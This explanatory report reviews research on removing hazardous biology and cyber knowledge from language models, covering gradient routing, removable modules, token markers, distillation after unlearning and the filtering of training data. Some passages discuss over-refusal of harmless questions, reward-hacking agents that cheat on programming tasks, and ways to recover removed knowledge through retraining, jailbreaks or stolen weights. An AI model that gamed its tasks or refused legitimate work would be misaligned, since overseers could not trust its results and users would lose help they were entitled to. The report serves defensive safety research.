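Gradient routing confines what a model learns from labeled hazardous text to a reserved group of parameters, which the developer can delete after training. If the model also stores what it learns from unlabeled hazardous text there, the deletion removes that knowledge too. Labeling only part of the data could then be enough.

### Choosing where a model learns

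In the backward pass, the training software calculates a gradient for each parameter, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Ordinary training changes all the parameters together, so what a model learns about viruses can end up anywhere in the network. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a multiplier, called a mask, that depends on the text's label:

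new value = old value − learning rate × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 leaves the parameter unchanged.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and used it to remove knowledge from a small language model. They added neurons, trained the model so that labeled text from the forget domain mainly updated those neurons, and then deleted them. A few steps of training on harmless text repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

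They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget domain was the stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They labeled varying shares of these stories and treated the rest as harmless. Whenever some labels were missing, routing removed more knowledge of the tree stories than filtering did, even after the models were retrained on 64 of those stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text. When every tree story had a label, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining.

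Cloud and colleagues also tried very narrow labels on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "genome", "influenza" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's biology papers (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two examples from the WMDP collection, which is a very weak attempt to recover the removed knowledge. Afterward, loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on WMDP's papers, but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the result, so the model had lost more than the routed words.

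### Three kinds of training text

Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking. The table shows how it treats each kind of training text.

| Training text | Forward pass (predicting) | Backward pass (learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled hazardous | The model uses all its parameters | Only the reserved parameters change |
| Unlabeled | The model uses all its parameters | All parameters change |
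| Labeled harmless | The reserved parameters are set to zero | Only the other parameters change |

The harmless text trains the model to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer permanently sets them to zero, and the model should then perform about as it did without them during training.

Cloud and colleagues had masked the signals that pass backward between layers. This also alters the gradients in earlier layers and lets hazardous text update some parameters that survive the deletion. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally and then set the unwanted ones to zero. In their Wikipedia experiment, the older method was so inefficient that a fully trained model performed only about as well as a model with a simple filter had after a fifth of its training.

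### Why unlabeled text might go to the right place

Absorption is the tendency of unlabeled hazardous text to update the parameters already set aside for labeled hazardous text. Suppose a model has learned some Spanish from labeled stories and stored it in its reserved parameters. When the model trains on an unlabeled Spanish story, those parameters are active, so it already predicts many of the words well. Training pushes up the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the reserved parameters raise p from 0.1 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the rest of the network has less to learn from the story.

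This can happen only if the reserved parameters help predict the unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested an older design, DEMix, in which each domain has its own module and only one module runs at a time. Deleting the tree module made the model worse at tree stories only when every tree story had a label. When some had no label, the other module learned about trees from them.

To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained on English and Spanish stories and measured how strongly new stories would change each group of parameters, relative to the size of those parameters. Without masking, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English stories in the reserved parameters, but the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the rest of the network. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. They trained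 this model with every Spanish story labeled, so the test doesn't show whether the reserved parameters specialize equally well when many labels are missing.

Later evidence is weaker. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In exploratory experiments, they did not find as strong a separation between the gradients. They point out that routing could also work more simply. If the reserved parameters already predict a text well, every update from that text is smaller, even if those parameters don't take a larger share of it.

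### How much leaks through

Leakage measures how much a model still knows, after the deletion, from hazardous text that had no label:

leakage = hazardous tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabeled hazardous tokens in the training data

To find the top number, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They then looked up the amount of Spanish that gave the same loss as the routed model.

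The largest model in this experiment had 64 million parameters and trained on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish translations. The researchers reserved about 3% of each layer for Spanish and deleted that part after training. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144 million, or about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. A filter would have needed 99.87% recall to let through only 965,000 Spanish tokens.

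Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, which suggests that routing might improve with scale. But larger models also train on larger corpora. If the amount of unlabeled hazardous text grew tenfold and leakage halved, the model's effective exposure to that text would still be five times as high.

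These leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model give Spanish words unreasonably low probabilities, which raises the loss even if some of the knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues usually correct for this by adjusting the model's output scores, but they didn't when measuring leakage.

With the correction, the routed model's loss on Spanish almost matched that of a model trained on no Spanish, even when 1% of the Spanish had no label. A filter that missed the same 1% was clearly worse at keeping the model from learning Spanish. The routed model was somewhat worse at English, finishing about where the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

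Shilov and colleagues then varied both kinds of labeling error. Filtering matched routing at removing Spanish only when recall was 100%, and routing's advantage was largest when recall was between 40% and 80%. Routing usually gave a higher loss on English, but this penalty shrank as the labels got worse.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the Spanish experiment, the researchers removed labels on purpose. Their Wikipedia experiment used the errors of a real topic classifier. The classifier gave each article a single subject, so an article about medicine could contain a lot of unlabeled biology. They trained models with 254 million parameters and compared routing against two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

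The table gives each model's compute ratio, which is the share of an unfiltered model's training compute that the unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. It is the inverse of the compute slowdown. A good method has a low ratio on biology and a high ratio on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
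| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Routing removed the most biology and kept more of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter. Its ratio of 0.95 on general subjects is its compute penalty, which Shilov and colleagues give as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models scored above 1 because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on extra text about general subjects. If a hazard were much rarer than biology is on Wikipedia, filtering would save little compute, and routing's disadvantage relative to filtering would be closer to 5%.

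The penalty on neighboring subjects is more worrying. The routed model predicted text about medicine, chemistry and environmental science only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 62% of the compute, compared with 93% for the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues argue that routing is still the better trade-off, because at any given loss on these subjects the routed model did worse on biology. But the weak filter had already cut biology to a ratio of 0.05, so a developer who was satisfied with that and wanted to keep medicine would prefer the weak filter. The researchers found similar trade-offs when they removed articles about the military and warfare instead of biology.

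The routed model was about as hard to retrain as the filtered ones. Recovery took 92 million tokens of biology text after either routing or strict filtering, and 85 million after weak filtering. Some of that resistance could have come from the routed model being slightly worse in general. To test this, Shilov and colleagues also retrained versions of the filtered models whose original training had stopped early, when they were only as good as the routed model at general subjects. The routed model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one in this comparison, but it recovered faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had left some of its biology knowledge easy to restore.

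### Several removable modules in one model

Selective Gradient Masking can leave the complete model weak in the forget domain even before developers delete the reserved parameters. In the Wikipedia experiment, the complete model had a compute ratio of only 0.15 on biology. Looser masking raised this to 0.70, but it also raised the ratio after deletion from 0.01 to 0.12. A developer who only wants to remove the knowledge can ignore the complete model's weakness, but it matters to one who also wants to offer that model to some users, which the next section covers.

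Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, for that purpose. GRAM adds a small removable module for each hazardous domain to a model's large core. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts with both the core and the virology module. That module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time. In an experiment with children's stories, letting the core learn from all of the specialized text instead of none raised the compute ratio on the topics the model was supposed to keep from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also raised the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

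The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, 0.25% of the total, and the core learned from half of the specialized batches. The researchers tested five capability profiles, one with the core alone and four with the core and a single module. Filtering required training a separate model for each profile. GRAM produced all five from one training run, with results close to those of the filtered models on general text, retained domains and removed domains. Retraining on about half a million tokens from each removed domain restored the knowledge about as slowly in GRAM as in the filtered models, but mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method.

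Developers can also turn on any combination of modules. Four modules allow 16 configurations from one training run, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. When Roland and colleagues turned on all four, the model was as good at virology as it was with the virology module alone.

GRAM performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, so its gap to unfiltered models also widened with size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models still learned more about the removed subjects in absolute terms. Every piece of text in these scaling runs had a correct label, so the results don't show whether GRAM also works at those sizes when some labels are missing.

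### The test with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels only in models with 400 million parameters. They removed the labels from half of the training data, both general and specialized. The filter kept all the unlabeled text, so it missed half of the hazardous material. GRAM kept the core and all four modules active on the unlabeled text and updated all of them.

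After the researchers deleted the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the four hazardous domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. This means an unfiltered model would need 60% of its training to match GRAM's knowledge of these domains, and 85% to match the filtered model's. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the filtered model.

The ratio of 0.60 is high partly because small models predict specialized text largely from their general knowledge of language. In a separate experiment with complete labels, a 200-million-parameter GRAM model had a ratio of 0.69. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that GRAM was not much less effective with half the labels missing.

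Roland and colleagues also tested low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which are small add-ons that a developer trains after the main model is finished. With complete labels, adapters worked about as well as GRAM. With half the labels missing, they did no better than the filter, at 0.85, because the main model had already learned from the unlabeled hazardous text. A removable part meant to hold hazardous knowledge therefore has to be active while the main model trains on unlabeled text.

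The gap between 0.60 and 0.85 is much larger than the variation among the three runs of each method, but two features of the test favor GRAM. It performed well only after the researchers made its core slightly smaller and its modules much smaller for this test. More importantly, the test compared it with a weak filter, which had 50% recall. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had 98% recall on its test documents, and nobody has compared GRAM with a filter that good. The closest evidence is the Spanish experiment with 1% of the labels missing, in which routing still removed more than the filter.

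### Labels that are missing for a reason

In these controlled tests, labels were missing from hazardous text at random. If half are missing, about half the papers on each virus are still labeled, so the virology module can learn something about every virus. But a real classifier's misses tend to cluster, and it may miss every paper on one technique. Routing then helps only if what the module learns about other techniques also helps it predict text about that one.

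There are some signs that partial labels could be enough. Cloud and colleagues trained a model while routing a single token, "California", to one position in its internal state. The tokens most closely associated with that position came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had never routed. The Wikipedia labels also had a systematic gap, because the classifier left the biology in medical articles unlabeled. The routed model trained on those articles and still ended up with less biology knowledge than a model whose filter had removed them.

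But this spreading could also affect harmless text. If labeling California also affects Oregon, labeling dangerous virology might also pull vaccine research into the module, and deleting the module would remove both. This may partly explain why routing did so much more damage than the weak filter to medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

Ward and colleagues tested systematic misses more directly. They used a monitor that never detected certain kinds of cheating during reinforcement learning, and routing usually suppressed those kinds too. Part of the explanation is that a model that already earns rewards by cheating in a detectable way is less likely to discover other ways to cheat. That may not apply to pretraining, where the corpus contains the missed documents whatever the model does. Ward and colleagues add that routing can fail if what the reserved parameters learn from detected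 cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

Researchers could test this in pretraining by repeating the GRAM experiment with no labels for one family of viruses and complete labels for the others. If deleting the virology module removed as much knowledge of the unlabeled family as of the others, routing could make up for a classifier consistently missing one kind of text. If it removed only knowledge of the labeled families, routing would handle the most important misses little better than filtering does. Planted text would be a harder test, because an attacker can deliberately make it unlike the labeled text.

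### Labels for harmless text

A developer who uses routing also needs some text that is reliably labeled harmless. In the Wikipedia experiment, a random tenth of the articles on other subjects were labeled harmless, as were a quarter of the English stories in the main Spanish tests. The researchers added no errors to these labels, even when they removed or corrupted others.

Mislabeling a hazardous document as harmless could do serious damage, because the document then trains the model while the reserved parameters are off, and absorption can't protect the rest of the network. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist missed an estimated 80,000 hazardous documents. If a developer gave harmless labels to a random tenth of the documents that passed the blocklist, about 8,000 of those hazardous documents would be labeled harmless.

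The developer could avoid most such errors by labeling only text far from any hazard, such as recipes and sports reports. But the model would then get little practice at ordinary biology without its reserved parameters, so deleting them might do more damage to its general knowledge of biology. The most useful "harmless" labels are probably those on text close to the hazard, which is also the text most likely to need an expert to label it.

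Perfect labels may not be necessary. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of AI agents doing programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. They labeled only a fifth of the cheating examples, chosen at random. For the harmless practice, they used a random 1% of the unlabeled examples, although about 44% of those involved cheating. After they removed the reserved part, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. With the same prompt, a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of the tasks. This was a single run, and it suppressed a habit in an existing model, which may be easier than keeping knowledge out of a new one.

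### Labeling by source

Another approach needs no hazard labels during training. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each of about six million articles its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. One other group of neurons was active for all articles. The model tended to store facts found in only one article in that article's neurons, and facts found in several articles in the always-active group.

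Turning off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and kept facts that also appeared in others, much as retraining without the article would. A developer who discovered a dangerous document after training could therefore remove its effect without retraining the model.

But this design would work poorly for a hazard described on many pages. The model would probably store the repeated facts in the common neurons, so turning off the neurons for individual pages wouldn't remove them. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this for the Harry Potter books by treating related text as one source, and the removal then resisted retraining. To do the same for a weapons technique, a developer would have to group the relevant documents before training, which again requires labels.

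### From loss to a finished chatbot

All of this evidence, apart from the fine-tuning by Ward and colleagues, comes from measuring how well models predict text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for WMDP's questions to be informative. The researchers did check that the higher loss on biology came from many tokens and not a few extreme ones, which makes it more likely that the model had lost real knowledge. Even so, the models may have lost less ability than the loss suggests.

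The effects of later training are also unknown. Roland and colleagues did not test whether chat training strengthens or weakens the separation between the core and the modules. If the developer deletes the modules after chat training, the core may rely on them by then. If the developer deletes them first, any hazardous text in the chat data will train the core directly. A developer who wanted several versions of the model might also have to run chat training and safety tests on each, which would use some of the compute that GRAM saves.

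### Which method wins at which coverage

The results so far favor routing whenever some hazardous text has no label, at least for removing knowledge.

| Hazardous text with a label | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tree stories | Filtering resists retraining best |
| 100% | Four dual-use domains | GRAM and filtering remove about the same amount |
| 99% | Spanish | Routing removes more but does slightly worse on English |
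| 80% | Spanish | Routing does as well as a filter with 99.87% recall |
| 60% | Spanish | Routing does about as well as a filter with 99.2% recall |
| 50% | Four dual-use domains | GRAM's compute ratio is 0.60, the filter's 0.85 |

The 99.2% is an estimate from the highest leakage in that range, 2% of the 40% of Spanish text that had no label.

When labels are complete and accurate, filtering is the standard to match, and a developer who needs only one version of a model has little reason to use anything more complicated. When labels cover between 50% and 99% of the hazardous data, routing removes more than filtering, as long as the missing labels are spread roughly at random. It is unclear which method is better when the missing labels are concentrated in one topic.

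These percentages are shares of the hazardous text, so coverage can be very low even after experts label many documents. By the earlier estimate, O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus contained about 4.1 million hazardous documents. If experts labeled 10,000 of them, coverage would be 0.24%, far below anything in the table. A developer would still need to train a classifier on those labels and run it over the corpus.

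Routing is therefore a poor way to save computation. For a 100-billion-parameter model, a 5% penalty would be nearly 40 times the 0.13% of training compute needed to label the whole corpus with ModernBERT-Large. The better reason to accept the penalty is that the classifier makes mistakes. The developer could run the classifier on the whole corpus, route the text it confidently flags, and leave the uncertain text unlabeled.

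This would keep much of the borderline science that a strict filter discards, but the developer would also have to train on hazardous text that the filter would have removed. The complete model would contain the hazardous knowledge until the deletion, so anyone who stole it before then would get that knowledge. Removing the most dangerous documents before training would reduce this risk but leave the reserved parameters with fewer clear examples to learn from, and nobody has measured how many they need.

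## What should be done with text that is both dangerous and useful?

Someone designing a vaccine and someone building a weapon may need the same paper on how to modify a virus. Security engineers write exploits, programs that break into a system through a flaw, to find out how serious the flaw is. Two experts could agree on what such a text contains but label it differently because they disagree about how many readers would misuse it and how much harm those readers could do. A better classifier would match one expert's labels more closely, but the other expert would still consider many of them wrong.

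In cybersecurity, wording does little to distinguish dangerous text from useful text. To find hands-on attack text, *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) used a keyword list that includes basic processor instructions, the common programming function "printf" and a popular debugger, all of which are also used by people who repair software. Unlike in biology, the researchers also had to train their model on harmless security material, because it otherwise tended to refuse ordinary security questions.

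### Three labels instead of two

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide biology into three groups instead of two.

| Group | Examples | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | Obtaining dangerous live pathogens, evading the checks on DNA orders | No general users; developers should also remove it from training data |
| Dual-use research of concern | Detailed general methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
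| Related biology | Ordinary biology, and basic facts about risky topics | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 test questions and kept only those that reviewers agreed on after three rounds. This made the test clean, but it probably left out the cases that labelers would disagree about most.

The researchers put the questions to 52 language models, which refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of those in the first two groups. Only 10 of these 398 questions were consistently refused by every model. Much of the variation must come from weak safeguards, but even careful developers had trouble separating dangerous questions from similar harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the dangerous questions than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes were concentrated in topics close to the dangerous ones.

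Developers also change which questions their models refuse. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models some weeks later, one model's refusal rate on the dangerous questions had risen by 28 percentage points, and two others' rates had fallen by 12 and 15 points. A company can make such changes within weeks, but text it has deleted from a pretraining corpus stays out of the model until the company trains on it.

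### What a broader definition costs

A broad definition of hazardous text can exclude a lot of material from neighboring subjects for little extra safety. For example, Shilov and colleagues' strict Wikipedia filter removed hardly more biology than their weak one but far more of the related sciences.

Toxicity filters have a similar problem. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a web corpus after removing documents that scored above various toxicity thresholds. They then measured how well the models answered questions unrelated to toxicity.

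| Share of corpus kept | Change in average score (%) | Change on biomedical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 95% | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| 86% | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| 76% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| 61% | −2.7 | −2.5 |

Most of the biomedical loss came with the first 5% of documents removed, perhaps because the classifier mistook frank writing about bodies for abuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the average score rose by 1.7% when they removed the least toxic 8% of documents instead.

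A narrow definition keeps text on neighboring subjects but also leaves more of the dangerous text in the corpus. With the three-group scheme, developers could compromise by deleting only the most dangerous material and handling the second group another way.

### Marking text and keeping it

One alternative is to mark hazardous text and train on it anyway. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a method of this kind, called conditional training, on models with 124 million parameters. A classifier scores every sentence, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from all the text and also learns which kind follows each marker. When using the model, the developer starts the prompt with the "good" marker to elicit the good kind.

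Marking sentences by their toxicity scores during pretraining lowered the average toxicity of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering did. Introducing the markers only after ordinary pretraining worked much less well. The method doesn't reduce the amount of labeling, because every sentence needs a score.

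Token Inoculation, the method that Lee, Han and Yun propose, applies a similar idea to dangerous knowledge and needs far fewer labels. They started with existing chat models and took the following steps:

1. They used a small model to turn sentences from WMDP's hazardous biology papers into embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of 1,000 sentences with laboratory words such as "plasmid" (call the average m) and of 1,000 with clinical words such as "patient" (call it c). The hazard score of a sentence with embedding e is the cosine of the angle between e and m − c.
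2. They put a special token in front of each sentence that scored above 0.15, which was 40.5% of them. They then continued pretraining on 5,000 of these papers and 10,000 general documents.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the token just before the correct answer. They also included 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token, plus about 7,100 ordinary examples.

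In normal use the token is absent, so the model should refuse. The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters. Refusals count as wrong answers, so WMDP scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU (biology, virology and non-science subjects) | Open-ended hazardous questions: answers with usable detail | Open-ended virology questions refused |
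|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% | 3.5% | 48.2% |
| Unlearning | 22.9% | 72.7% | 13.8% | 0% |

Refusal training on its own was the safest method, but it made the model refuse many harmless questions. The unlearned model almost never refused and usually gave wrong answers, but some of those answers still contained usable procedures or quantities. Token Inoculation gave the best balance, although the model refused nearly a third of ordinary virology questions. Token Inoculation also worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where the WMDP score fell only to 30.2% and the MMLU score dropped from 71.9% to 56.2%.

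Lee, Han and Yun also compared narrow and broad definitions by varying how much text they marked. When they marked only 25% of sentences, the model answered more of the hazardous questions, while marking 86% lowered its virology score. The best threshold was close to the hazard level of the questions used in fine-tuning.

The labels were crude. They came from 33 groups of keywords and a set of machine-written questions, and no experts judged individual documents. One marked sentence says that certain immune cells control infection with the Epstein–Barr virus, which is textbook immunology. A filter would have deleted that sentence, but with this method the model still learns from it. This tolerance for false alarms is the method's main attraction for dual-use text.

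### Who could misuse the marker?

Typing the token into a question is an obvious attack, but it didn't work. The 14-billion-parameter model refused 88.8% of hazardous questions with the token typed in and 86.3% without it. A provider can also remove the token from the software that processes users' text, so that the typed characters break into ordinary fragments. With the token removed, the model refused 97.3% of the time.

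But the model still has the knowledge. When the provider's own software put the token at the start of the answer, the WMDP score returned to 80.4%. After extra refusal training on jailbreak prompts, accuracy on open-ended hazardous questions fell to 1.3% without the token but was 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7%. Anyone who steals the weights, or who works for the provider and can insert the token, gets the full capability, so Lee, Han and Yun recommend the method only for models that users reach through a company's service. Chen and colleagues' objection to marked training data, that a jailbreak may bring the knowledge out, still applies.

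Nobody has yet tested the method from the start of pretraining. If the definition of hazard changes, the developer has to mark the text again and retrain, though retraining an existing model takes much less computation than a new pretraining run.

### Distilling from a model that has unlearned

Unlearning usually only hides knowledge, and a little retraining can restore it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep the hidden knowledge out of a new model. The method applies unlearning to a trained model, then trains a second model, starting from random parameters, to match the first model's probabilities for each next token. The second model isn't trained on which token actually came next, so if the first model's predictions about a hazardous subject are useless, the second can't learn the subject from them.

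The researchers first showed that a model can behave as if it lacks a capability and still relearn it quickly. They trained a model on English and Korean, then trained it further until its outputs matched those of a model that had never trained on Korean. It still relearned Korean quickly. A new model trained to give the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never trained on it.

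Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more repair. At the strongest settings, the repaired models resisted retraining about as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The method required labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data and took 60% to 80% as many training steps as training a new model from scratch.

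Distillation saves less computation than it seems to. By the earlier rule of thumb, running a teacher of the same size adds a third to the computation for each training step. Distillation therefore takes about 80% to 107% of the computation for a new training run, on top of the original run. That is still reasonable for a developer that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one.

The results on real hazards are weaker. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to restore but lowered the MMLU score by about 4.9%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

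Distillation also leaves developers to decide what counts as hazardous. If the teacher has lost vaccine research along with weapons research, the student will lack both. In *DUET* (2026), distilling from a teacher that had unlearned too aggressively damaged general knowledge and still didn't remove the target knowledge well. Distillation is useful for dual-use text because the developer can keep the original model for trusted users and release only the student.

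### Do models need exposure to harmful text?

Some researchers argue that a model has to learn from harmful text to recognize and refuse it. The evidence is mostly about toxicity. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the models whose training data was most heavily filtered for toxicity generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. Models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best at identifying it.

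Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, to a fixed amount of clean web text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixes containing 0% to 25% 4chan posts. Then they tried steering, which shifts a model's internal state away from toxicity while it writes.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity score (0 to 100) | Loss on ordinary text |
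|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |

With 4chan in its training data, the model was more toxic before steering but much easier to correct. Weak steering made it less toxic than a model trained without 4chan under strong steering, and did less damage to its general ability. The researchers think the extra examples gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so steering interfered less with unrelated concepts. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

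The benefit depended on the correction method. Adding 10% 4chan data lowered toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5 with a form of training based on people's preferences, but only from 39.3 to 37.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the steered 4chan model and 46% of the time against the steered clean model. The test used only 200 prompts, so that difference could easily be chance.

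However, recognizing a subject is easier than being competent in it. A model can learn to recognize questions about biological weapons from news reports and history books without learning how to make the weapons. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models had very little medical knowledge, yet the better of them learned to refuse health questions more reliably than an unfiltered model did. A company that serves its own model can also use a separate classifier to recognize dangerous questions, and could start with the one that labeled its training data.

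Exposure probably matters more for fine distinctions within a subject. Lee, Han and Yun varied the share of correct answers in their fine-tuning examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones (a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). But this compares models taught true answers with models taught more false ones, not with models that never learned the subject. Precise refusals also matter less if a model knows nothing dangerous about the subject.

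### Fuller models for vetted users

Developers could avoid part of the dilemma by giving different people different models. Roland and colleagues compare this to a long-standing rule in computer security that each user should have only the permissions their work requires. They consider separately trained models ideal. Removable modules, Token Inoculation and distillation are cheaper ways to approximate them.

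Marshall and colleagues would let verified researchers ask about the second group of topics. They also tag questions about officially regulated pathogens, so that a provider could let someone ask about virus engineering in general but not about those pathogens. For the most dangerous group, even biosecurity specialists would need further vetting, and would get access mainly to test what a model can still do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes privileged access for defenders as one priority.

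Vetting moves some of the labeling problem from documents to people. A provider can wrongly reject a small laboratory with no well-known affiliation, or approve an account that someone later steals. But it can revoke access after a mistake, which it can't do once it has released a model publicly.

Restrictions at one company also achieve less if another company's model answers freely. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 dangerous questions in BioTIER. Those answers weren't graded for accuracy, so a stricter company may still be withholding something valuable if its model is much more capable.

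### Restricting data at the source

Some of the most useful data for designing a dangerous virus comes from laboratory measurements. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling new data of this kind before developers can download it, and defines five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, with no restrictions |
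| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Measurements of variants with enhanced traits, from families that could cause human pandemics |

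*Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with a co-author of the proposal, puts the restricted share at about 1% of biological data. Scientists would work with data at the highest levels in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their programs on the data but can take out only results that someone has checked. They could not export the weights of a model trained there on very hazardous data.

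This approach makes labeling much easier, because the laboratory that produces a dataset knows which virus it studied and what it measured. It also addresses a weakness of filtering, which is that an attacker who has the data can easily undo it.

It can do little about sequences that are already public, or about ordinary text. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that they based their levels on the assumption that measurements matter more than sequences alone, although some models use only sequences to predict how well a virus will survive and spread. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, testers got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts, even though its developers had removed such proteins from its training data.

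The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises another concern, that restrictions could delay the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials recognize the outbreak, but the restrictions could still slow scientists in the first weeks, when they are working out what they are dealing with.

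### The same tools in the hands of censors

The methods used to filter virology out of training data can also filter out history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship, and that pretraining filters give the deepest control. A user can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal, but can't retrieve a fact the model never learned. They cite reports that Chinese companies use keyword lists to help remove politically "problematic" information from training data, and that the Communist Party's newspaper has built a corpus of approved text. The effect can spread to other developers' models, since Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, the script used for much heavily controlled text.

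The best reply is that censors need little help from safety research. A government can ban foreign models, as China has done, or use a simple blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a blocklist can remove most of a technical subject. Abandoning hazard filters would leave censors with nearly all their current powers and give up a safeguard against weapons. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop either.

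This reply is weaker for methods that make filters more precise. A crude political filter damages a model's knowledge of neighboring subjects, which gives a company or government some reason not to use one. Research that reduces this damage for biology filters could also reduce it for political censorship.

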